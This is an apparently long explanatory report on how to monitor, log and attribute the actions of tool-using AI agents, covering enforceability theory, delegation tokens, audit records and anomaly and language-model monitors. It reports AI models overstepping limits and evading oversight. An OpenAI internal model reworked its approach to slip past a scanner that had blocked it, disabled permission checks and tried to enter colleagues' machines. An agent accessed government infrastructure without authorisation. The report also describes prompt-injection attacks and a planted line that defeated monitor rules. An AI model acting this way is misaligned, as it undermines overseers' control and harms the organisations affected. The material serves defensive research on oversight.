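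Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so by some definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. The limit on refunds is a safety property, because once the agent has paid out 1,520 euros within the hour, it has broken the limit regardless of what it does later.

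A monitor cannot enforce a guarantee that something will eventually happen. Suppose every customer who returns a broken lamp must get a refund. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. At most, it could block all other actions until the agent pays, which is how Schneider treats a seller who has taken a customer's money.

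Adding a deadline to a rule makes it clear when the rule has been broken, but doesn't make the rule enforceable, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a three-minute ban on logging in after a failed attempt by blocking logins, but it can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three minutes.

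Schneider's result also implies that monitors can't precisely enforce limits on information flow, which matters more for agents that handle confidential data. An email reveals nothing about a salary if the agent would have written the same email whatever the salary was. A monitor observes only one run, so it can't check what the agent would have written otherwise. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to send anything after it reads confidential data. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. At a support desk, it would block nearly every reply, because the agent has to read the customer's record first.

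*VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that builds on Schneider's work and includes rules against certain data flows. Tracing these flows seems feasible when they appear in the recorded events, as when a file's contents go straight into a message. A salary that the agent paraphrases as "well above the team average" would presumably be harder to trace.

Some of Schneider's limits apply only to monitors that can only allow a step or stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions or insert its own. The shop's monitor could, for example, issue an overdue refund itself. The Chinese Wall doesn't require these extra abilities, and Ligatti and colleagues list it among the rules that monitors have enforced just by halting programs.

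All these results assume that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the rule works only if its definition of sending covers them all. This condition is hard to meet when an agent can write and run its own code.

The monitor also needs records of the facts its rule refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, one of which required an approval before any payment. The runs came from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection tests, and contained no record of approvals. The rule therefore flagged every payment, as a per-action rule would have. Across all tasks, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful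 attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. The records also had no timestamps, so they couldn't be used to test an hourly limit like the shop's.

### Evidence from AI agents

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measures what monitors miss when they check each action separately. It contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but that action breaks company policy in only one of them. For example, policy allows an agent to send a marketing draft to an outside platform unless an earlier step added internal prices to the draft. When a language model judged only the final action, it flagged 9% of the violations. When it first worked out the relevant facts from the earlier steps, such as the draft's contents and any missing approvals, it flagged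 96% and still accepted 94% of the harmless workflows.

The 9% is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only violations that no individual action reveals. They also audited a real company's marketing agent over four weeks, and there the earlier steps raised detection by 49 percentage points rather than 87. That is still a large difference, but it comes from one agent at an unnamed company. Having the history was not enough by itself. A rule-based check that could read the earlier steps but didn't work out these facts from them left 92% of the violations in the 100 workflow pairs unresolved.

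Coding agents can do harm this way without an attacker. *SABER* (2026) tested them in project workspaces and counted runs in which a series of individually plausible actions led to harm. The share ranged from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model and averaged 21.0%. These runs come from a safety benchmark, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) documents a case from inside the company, outside a benchmark. An internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the model tried to obtain them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then changed its approach so that the scanner would no longer detect what it was doing, and openly told the user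 why.

OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. The company suggests asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. After this and other incidents, it paused access to the model, then restored limited access once it had added safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory.

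The example fits OpenAI's conclusion only in part. The steps passed a scanner that searched for one kind of content, but a person who read the model's explanation of a single step would probably have objected, so a better check on individual actions might have caught the behaviour. The history still matters, because the scanner's earlier refusal shows that the model was evading a limit rather than trying something new. OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and doesn't say how many runs it examined, so its account shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

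### Would better permissions be enough?

Part of the problem in these examples is that the agents had too much access. An agent that can't read internal prices can't send them to anyone, whatever the order of its steps. Narrowing access is usually the better first step, because the restriction works even if the monitor's record is incomplete.

The shop's payment system could accept refunds only for the order on the open ticket, to the card that paid for it, and up to its price. These limits would stop an agent from refunding the same lamp 60 times, though the system would need a small sequence rule of its own to track what it had already refunded on each order. They would not stop the agent from refunding 60 different orders whose customers had only asked for a delivery date. The agent needs permission to refund any of these orders because any of the lamps might be broken.

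The same division appears in the other cases:

| Harm | Narrower access that removes it | What remains if the task needs the access |
|---|---|---|
| Total: many small refunds | Refunds only up to the price of the order on the ticket | Unwarranted refunds on many different orders |
| Order: payment before delivery | No payment tool for the agent that orders goods | An agent hired to pay invoices pays one too early |
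| Combination: salaries worked out from several files | No access to offer letters | An agent that plans staff budgets needs both budgets and offer letters |
| Destination: internal prices sent outside | No access to price files | An agent that writes discount campaigns needs the prices and the outside platform |

Splitting a task between two agents with narrower permissions helps if they rarely need to communicate. If one agent has to send its results to the other, those results can include the confidential data, as with the advisory and trading agents.

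A defender of permissions could make them depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent might be allowed to email outsiders only until it opens a confidential file. Schneider connects his work to the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its task requires, and argues that richer rules can define that minimum more precisely. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give an example in which an AI agent may issue a refund only after an approval, and only up to 42 dollars. Two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, whose software their system builds on. Such a rule can reasonably be called a permission, but the system that enforces it needs a reliable record of whether the approval took place.

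## What must be recorded to know which agent did what, and for whom?

A rule such as "refund only after an approval" works only if the monitor can check who approved the refund and for which order. Many systems that agents use don't record this, because their designers assumed that whoever logged in also wanted the action. That assumption often fails with agents. An employee may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, and the database then receives a request from an account that may belong to none of them.

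### Where attribution gets lost

Suppose Ana, on the shop's support team, assigns customer 4471's ticket to the support agent. The agent needs the order history, so it starts a second agent, a sub-agent, to look it up. The sub-agent queries the order database, returns the answer and shuts down eight seconds after it started. The database log records this in one line, with an account name, a time and a query. Whether anyone can trace that line back to Ana depends on how the agents logged in.

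If all 20 agents share one service account, the log line could have come from any of them, or from the nightly stock report that uses the same account. The query's timestamp helps little, because the agents together produce more than one entry per second at 6,000 actions an hour.

The shop could let the agents use Ana's login instead, but then the log would record their database queries under her name, though she has never written one. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that when an agent acts under a person's credentials, its actions are indistinguishable from that person's in every audit log. Investigators then can't establish which of the two was responsible. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and company credentials. It warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the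 assurance that someone who authorised a transaction can't later plausibly deny it. For example, Ana could falsely deny approving a refund, or be blamed for one she didn't know about.

Many agents log in with a fixed key that stays valid for months. The key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone with a copy can make the same calls. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. So a log entry for a call made with the support agent's key shows only that the caller had the key.

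The sub-agent's short life also makes it harder to investigate. An agent that exists for eight seconds has no history from which to learn its normal behaviour, and when an investigator looks into the query a week later, there is no running program to examine. The investigator can trace the identifier in the log only if somebody kept a register of which agent it belonged to, who started it and with what instructions. Few companies keep such a register up to date. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem*, 21% of organisations maintained a real-time inventory of their agents.

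Even if a company gives every agent its own key, its records may not show that an agent was acting for Ana. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, explains that when one agent calls a second, which then calls a service, the service often receives only the second agent's credential, without the user's original request or the limits that came with it. In the shop, the database would receive a lookup agent's request for an order history, but nothing to show that the lookup was for Ana or should cover only customer 4471.

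### What a usable record contains

The 85-euro refund described at the start shows how much an ordinary log leaves out. The left-hand entries below are what a payment system typically stores about a request, and the right-hand entries are what the shop would need to reconstruct the case.

| Field | Ordinary API log | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | 14:02:07 |
| Acting identity | Support service account | Support agent, run 8812, with the versions of its model and instructions |
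| Delegated by | Not recorded | Ana, for a ticket from customer 4471 |
| Task text | Not recorded | "My lamp hasn't come yet. When will it arrive?" |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, 85 euros, customer 4471 | Refund, 85 euros, order 20913, original card, reason "arrived broken" |
| Data touched | Not recorded | Ticket, order history, attachment named "returns form" |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted, with a payment reference |
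| Parent action | Not recorded | Model output 7 of run 8812, which came after the agent opened the attachment |

Nobody could tell from the left-hand column which of the four causes described earlier was at work. The full record makes prompt injection the most likely, since the customer asked for a delivery date, but the agent opened an attachment and immediately afterwards refunded a lamp that had supposedly arrived broken. This is still an inference, because the record shows only that the agent read the attachment before issuing the refund. Someone has to read the attachment before concluding that it caused the refund.

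The acting identity includes the run and the versions because "the support agent" may behave differently after an update. If unwarranted refunds began on the day of a new version, investigators have fewer possible causes to check. Knowing who delegated the task helps with checking permissions as well as assigning blame, since an agent acting for Ana should not be able to do what Ana can't. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent can act for several parties within a single task, so one name may not be enough. The refund depends on both Ana, whose role allows refunds up to a certain amount, and the customer, whose request should limit the agent to that customer's own orders. If tickets reach the agent automatically, the delegating person field should name whoever set that up.

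Investigators need the task text to judge whether an action fitted the assignment, and the arguments to see what the action was. "Sent an email" is nearly useless without the recipient and the contents. The list of data touched makes it possible to apply the sequence rules from the previous section, such as a ban on outside messages after the agent opens a confidential file. The record should also include results, since they affect the agent's next step and can contain injected instructions.

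The parent action is the operation that directly started the one being recorded. Recording it links the log entries into a tree. For example, the parent of the sub-agent's database query is the support agent's lookup request, which traces back to the ticket. Without these links, an investigator has to guess from timestamps which entries belong together, which is hard when 20 agents are working at once.

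The agent shouldn't write the record itself. The scaffolding can do it, or a gateway that every tool call has to pass through. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a security team's compromised agent that uses the log access its job requires to delete every entry from the past 24 hours mentioning an attacker's network address. A common protection is to store with each entry a fingerprint, or hash, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An agent that can rewrite the whole log could also recompute all the fingerprints, so the operator would need to keep copies of them somewhere the agent can't reach.

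### Carrying the names along

A company can fill in the two identity fields reliably only if every system in the chain receives proof of who is asking and for whom. The usual first step is to give each agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, tied to verifiable facts such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would recheck this identity at every critical operation. SPIFFE, one framework that NIST mentions for this, issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so a program doesn't need a password in a file.

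The agent uses that identity to obtain tokens, which are small signed pieces of data that grant access. A token might allow the agent only to read the order database, and only for five minutes. A thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. NIST also recommends tying each token to its rightful holder, who must prove possession of a secret key at every use, so that a stolen copy is useless even within the five minutes.

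Token exchange keeps Ana's name attached when the work passes from one agent to the next. RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, defines how this works. The support agent sends the shop's authorisation server, which issues the tokens, both a token that represents Ana and a token that represents itself. The server checks whether this agent may act for Ana. If so, it issues a new token that names both of them. When the support agent hands the lookup to the sub-agent, the sub-agent makes a similar exchange, and the token that reaches the database contains something like this:

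```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "order-database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the principal, the person the agents are working for. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, here the lookup agent, and the inner "act" identifies the agent that acted before it. If the database logs all of this, an investigator can trace the log entry back through both agents to Ana.

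The standard also permits impersonation, in which the server issues a token with only Ana's name in it. A company that uses it this way ends up with the same log as if Ana had shared her password. A system that follows the standard must decide on access from the principal and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only, so the database couldn't refuse the query because of something about the support agent. The token also proves only that the server let the agent act for Ana, not that Ana wanted this particular refund.

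Newer specifications address part of this. Rich Authorization Requests allow a permission such as "refund at most 85 euros on order 20913" in place of a general right to issue refunds. Transaction Tokens, which NIST also discusses, are meant to pass a request's context through a chain of people and agents, and to help ensure that permissions shrink along the way.

Tokens identify the parties but don't show which of Ana's forty tickets that day led to the query. Engineers use a shared trace identifier for this. The first system in the chain generates a long random number and passes it on with each call, together with the identifier of the calling step, and every system logs both. An investigator can then search the logs for that number and reconstruct the whole tree of calls, provided every system passed the number on. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised the format for web requests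 in Trace Context, which many cloud services already support. The format doesn't prove that the number is genuine, so a hijacked program could attach its actions to someone else's trace. Investigators therefore still need the tokens to prove who was involved.

### Where the standards stand

Most of these techniques existed before AI agents did. NIST is working out how to combine them for agents, in a project that began with the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. In that paper, NIST asked for ways to link an agent's actions to its own identity and to the person who authorised them, and to track where the agent's prompts and input data came from. The paper drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said that standards are normally much more mature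 when the institute starts such work, and that the larger camp in the field would rather extend existing standards than replace them.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October it published ten principles for agents in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. A tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter should record its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to test combinations of commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide, but in November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent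 Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.) Companies that deploy agents now can adopt the principles, but have no finished NIST guide to implementing them.

Log formats are at a similar stage. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to trace requests through their software, has been adding fields for generative AI, including an agent's name, the tool it called and the conversation the call belonged to. The 2025 versions still marked these fields as under development and made the contents of prompts, tool arguments and results optional because they may be sensitive. A company that keeps this default records the tree of actions but not the task text. Security teams also use the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common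 format for recording who did what to which resource in events such as logins and API calls. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed, which suggests that no existing format had become the norm.

### How many companies can trace their agents

Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals in 2026. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that only 12.5% said they could consistently trace a complete path across all their agents, from the first instruction through tools to the outcome. In production, 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. Most of the others had to intervene manually or take the application offline.

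The 12.5% comes from a demanding question, since a company that can trace nine of its ten agents would have to answer no, just as one that can trace none would. More than six in ten respondents believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. That result is probably more useful because security teams actually have to do this work, though respondents were only estimating how long it would take.

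Salt sells products for this problem, so it benefits from low numbers. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI, got a much higher one. Its report *Agents in Production* surveyed 260 practitioners and leaders in AI engineering at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 47% called their systems easily traceable from end to end when something goes wrong. Monte Carlo asked people who build agents about their own systems, whereas Salt asked about every agent in the organisation, including those that other teams had set up. Builders may also overestimate how easy their own work is to follow. In both surveys, most respondents couldn't easily trace their agents, but the share who can might be anywhere between one in eight and one in two.

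A survey commissioned by Aembit, which sells identity management for software, found that 68% of organisations couldn't accurately tell agent activity from human activity. If that is roughly right, many companies can't even record who or what took an action. The Coalition for Secure AI's plan for adopting better controls begins with having a company register all its agents, abolish shared accounts and set up action logs that nobody can change afterwards.

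### Storage

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything becomes impractical. In their example, a bank that uses agents to take on new clients would have to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They give no figures, and storage alone looks affordable for a business like the shop. If a full record of each action takes 20 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text, 6,000 actions an hour produce 120 megabytes. Running around the clock, the agents would produce about one terabyte a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

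The records can take up much more space if the shop stores the model's entire input at every step, because that input includes all the earlier steps and grows as the task goes on. At 400 kilobytes per action, the total would be 21 terabytes a year, most of it repetition. Storing each step once, with a link to its parent, avoids the repetition. The larger expense is probably making the records searchable and having people or models read them, since both costs grow with every entry.

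Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging at a useful level of detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than, say, one that summarises meetings, which seems right. They also cite network monitoring, where engineers handle the volume by recording perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Such sampling is good for estimating traffic but poor for attribution. If the shop kept a random one in 1,000 actions, it would have a 6% chance of recording at least one of the 60 unwarranted refunds from the previous section, and it would almost certainly lack the steps that led to that refund.

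The shop could instead log every action but vary the detail. It would store refunds and outgoing messages in full. For routine lookups, it would note which record the agent opened and store a fingerprint of the contents. An investigator could later use the fingerprint to check whether a surviving copy matches the text the agent read. The text can't be recovered from the fingerprint, so web pages and attachments from strangers are worth storing in full. They may contain injected instructions, and the originals may have disappeared by the time someone investigates.

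### Records that other companies hold

The shop may be unable to assemble a full record because it doesn't own all the parts of the system. The ticket system, the model and the payment service may come from three suppliers. Each supplier keeps its own log, and Anthropic often can't tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same session. The shop can solve much of this by sending its agents' calls through its own gateway and recording them there. The United Arab Emirates is taking this approach across its federal government, where every AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, according to McMullen in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*.

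A gateway doesn't help an organisation that somebody else's agent breaks into. McMullen, a vendor's chief executive, cites an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a Services Australia statistics portal in June 2026. The agency learned of it only when OpenAI told it in September. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, puts the delay at 84 days. He also works for a security vendor, but he is right that the company that ran the agent holds the trajectory, while the victim has only its own access logs. If the victim deletes those logs after 30 days, as a company might to save money, it has no records left to check the operator's account of what happened.

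### When the agent's log is also an employee's

Ana's instructions to the agent are part of the task text. If she works with it all day, its log records when she started, how many tickets she handled, how she phrased things and what she had to correct. By monitoring its agents, a company can unintentionally monitor its staff in more detail than before.

European law limits what companies can record about their employees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages and dismissed him. The courts should have examined, among other things, whether the employer had told him about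 the monitoring in advance, how far it went and whether something less intrusive would have been enough. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which very likely includes an agent log that names the employee who delegated the task.

None of this prevents a company from recording who delegated a task, since finding out who authorised a payment is a legitimate purpose, but it does affect the log's design. The shop could replace Ana's name with a code in the everyday log and let only investigators look up the name. It could also rule out using the log to assess performance. Customers' data needs similar care, because a log with the full text of every ticket duplicates much of the customer database, often with weaker protection.

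### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk and to monitor how it operates in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period.

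The amending law described earlier postponed these duties and those on human oversight until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states what purposes logs must serve but doesn't list the fields they must contain. It lists fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use and the people who verified the results. The provider of an AI recruitment agent could therefore arguably comply with a log that shows every rejected applicant but not which manager gave the agent its task. Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough in the Australian case, in which the victim found out after 84 days. It might not be long enough to trace a faulty instruction, which can keep producing ordinary-looking entries until somebody questions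 the result.

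## How does a monitor judge a whole sequence of actions?

A person who reads the full record of the 85-euro refund can see fairly clearly what went wrong, but at 6,000 actions an hour, software has to do most of the reading. It can check each action against written rules that take earlier actions into account, or compare the sequence with patterns from past runs. It can also use a second language model to assess whether the actions fit the assignment.

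These methods need different inputs. Rules need reliable fields, such as the amount, the recipient and any approval. A trained model usually needs thousands of past runs from similar agents. A language model can work without past runs, but it needs the assignment and a readable record of the agent's actions.

### Rules with memory

A monitor that enforces such rules compares each proposed tool call with a few stored facts, such as the running total of refunds or a list of completed steps. It updates these facts whenever it allows a call.

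The monitor tracks sensitive data by storing labels for it. Suppose the agent reads customer 4471's home address. The monitor labels the address "4471 only". When the agent proposes an email, the monitor checks whether the text contains the address and who will receive it. Since the agent might paraphrase the address, a cautious monitor gives the same label to everything the agent writes after reading it. The agent could still answer customer 4471, but it would have to restart without the old text before answering anyone else.

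Somebody has to write the rules, and the right ones depend on the task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system built at Google in which a language model writes a policy for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the documentation of the tools. If Ana asked the agent to refund the lamp on order 20913, the policy might look like this in simplified form:

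```
get_order(id=20913)@order
  . issue_refund(order=20913, amount=PREDICATE(at_most_price_paid))
  . send_reply
```

The full stops mean "followed by", and "@order" stores the result of the lookup so that the next check can use the price. Sapien tracks how far the agent has got and blocks any call that the policy doesn't allow at that point, such as a refund before the lookup, a refund above the price paid, or a second refund. It reports each blocked call to the agent so that the agent can correct itself.

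Policies can also let the agent choose between actions, repeat them, or do separate jobs in any order. If Ana asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. Code can't check whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so Sapien uses a language model for such checks.

Sapien relies on the request coming from someone trustworthy. If the shop's agent took requests straight from customers, Sapien would write a policy for whatever the customer asked, including an unwarranted refund. To avoid this, the shop would have to start from an employee's request or a fixed policy.

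Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether any sequence of actions the policy allowed would complete the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks. On the longer tasks, plain lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. The agents' success rates stayed within a few percent of those without a policy, so the policies can't have blocked necessary steps often. Google builds agents and was testing its own system, but assuming an attacker with full control makes the test demanding.

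*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that checks even earlier, while the model is still generating the tool call. The system applies rules about the order in which actions must happen.

Rules depend on facts in the record, and an attacker may be able to write some of those facts. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about where a value came from, such as the account that receives a payment. These rules distinguished attacks from normal work better than their general rules did. But one planted line in the record defeated a simple version of these rules in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting a value only if it came from the lookup that was supposed to supply it, which didn't reduce detection or add false alarms. At the shop, the card number for a refund should similarly come from the payment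 system's entry for the order, not just from anywhere in the ticket.

### Models trained on past runs

Rules cover only what their writers anticipated. A model trained on past runs can flag a sequence for being unusual, though unusual sequences aren't necessarily harmful.

Researchers often report the results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real anomalies, and recall, another name for the detection rate, is the share of anomalies that the model flags:

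F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either is low. A precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.57 give an F1 of 0.69. The score also depends on how common anomalies are in the test. Anomalies often make up half of the test runs but only a tiny part of real work, so a high F1 doesn't mean most alerts in practice would be correct.

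The 0.69 is the best result from standard methods in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026). A language model turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for steps with similar meanings. Advani then averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and looked for unusual averages. This failed because one odd step among twenty barely changes the average, and averaging discards the order of the steps.

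Advani next trained a model to match each task with sequences that suit it, which raised F1 to about 0.82. This model can recognise a plan that belongs to a different task, but it still ignores the order of the steps. The final design reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. Training moves these numbers closer to those of the matching task and teaches a second part of the model to reconstruct the steps from them. Reconstruction works well for sequences like those in training and badly for unfamiliar ones. With both parts, F1 was 0.92 on the combined test set, and between 0.88 and 0.94 on its two halves.

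OpenAI's GPT-5 created the anomalies in that test by inserting one to three out-of-place steps into normal runs, such as closing the music app halfway through a music task. An unwarranted refund would probably be harder to spot. Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logged failures of systems with several agents. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

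*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses logs of normal tool calls to work out the order in which tools are normally called, without needing the agent's prompts or reasoning. The system splits the logs into short recurring units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For an agent that refers patients to specialists, one condition might be that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. The system flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions, as when foot pain leads to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

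The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two simulated agents, one at a clinic and one in purchasing. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.93, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the runs alone. However, the results depend heavily on the language model. The published figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 36% of the clinic's normal runs when it used the smaller Gemma 3, compared with 3% when it used DeepSeek-V3.

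In a further test inside a technology company, testers tampered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages, for example by making it write its report before it had verified the results. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 planted anomalies, or 94%. This result doesn't show how often TraceAegis would flag normal runs. A fixed order of stages also suits the method unusually well, whereas a support agent's steps vary from ticket to ticket.

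A model can learn from labelled mistakes instead of only from normal runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, used a language model to plant an error in each of about 31,700 good runs and continue the run from there. They then trained a small language model on most of the resulting pairs of good and flawed runs. The errors were failed tasks, needless repetition, and carrying on when a task was finished or impossible, so the test gives little evidence about how well the model would detect attacks.

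TrajAD also has to locate the error. It identified the exact step and gave a roughly matching description in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for untrained models. On a type of task left out of training, this rate fell to 38%, though TrajAD still detected anomalies about as well. The idea is to check the run at fixed intervals and return the agent to the step before any error. This could save a lot of work when the agent is writing code, but returning to an earlier step doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.

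| Test | Origin of the anomalies | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard, combined test | Synthetic, steps inserted by GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | about 5% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | Synthetic, generated for the test | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | about 3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | Synthetic, generated for the test | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | about 7% |
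| TraceAegis, company test | Planted by the company's testers | – | 0.94 | – | – |
| TrajAD | Synthetic, planted by a language model | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | – |

(The false-positive rates follow from the other published figures. TrajAD's F1 is an average of separate scores for normal and anomalous runs.)

Any of these systems could miss the 60 unwarranted refunds. On each ticket, the agent reads a message, looks up an order, issues a refund and replies, as it does on any other day. A model could detect the problem only by comparing each refund with the customer's request or by examining several tickets together.

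### A second language model as monitor

A language model can make that comparison without special training. The monitoring software gives it the assignment, the trajectory so far and a description of what counts as a violation. The model writes a short assessment and a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a threshold, the software pauses the agent or alerts someone. In the case of customer 4471, the model could detect that the refund doesn't fit the customer's question, even if nobody had written a rule about attachments.

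OpenAI built a monitor of this kind in 2026, after its long-running model worked around a scanner. The monitor reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives three examples. The model launched another coding agent with permission checks switched off, although it didn't need to. When a resource disappeared, the model logged into other machines in its user's area without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged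 to colleagues. It also ran a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

The last two seem minor mainly because the attempts failed. A security team would probably want to hear about an agent that tries to enter colleagues' machines, whether or not it succeeds.

OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it replayed, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught or how often they raised false alarms. Because the model's behaviour is partly random, it may not have attempted the same actions the second time. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they catch new kinds of misbehaviour. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but gives no figures.

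A pause also leaves the decision to a person, who may let the agent continue even when the alarm is right, as often happened in Yan's experiment.

For numbers, an academic test is more useful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tried 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic records. In some, a user split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In others, a tool result contained an injected instruction. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged no more than 10% of harmless runs. These are the results for four set-ups with the model Gemma 4:

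| What the monitor read and judged | Split-up goals flagged | Injection attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 82% |
| The whole record, judging the intent of the tasks | 96% | No threshold met the 10% limit |
| The whole record, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Relevant quotes from the record | 93% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole record helped, but what the monitor had to judge mattered more. In the injection test, the harmless and harmful runs contained the same injected instruction, but the agent ignored it in the harmless ones. A monitor that reacts to alarming text can't tell them apart. A company should therefore have its monitor judge what the agent is doing, rather than whether the conversation looks dangerous. Even then, with most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions wrongly flagged 28–48% of the runs in which an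 agent refused a harmful request.

Pramod and colleagues also measured when the alarm came. In one record, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. The researchers counted an alarm in this record as well timed if it came between messages 25 and 68. On split-up goals, the monitors that judged actions raised a well-timed alarm in only 33–50% of harmful runs.

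Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, which is better than too late because stopping the run at message 14 would still have prevented the theft. But a person who investigates at that point may see only a draft email from the IT department and let the agent continue.

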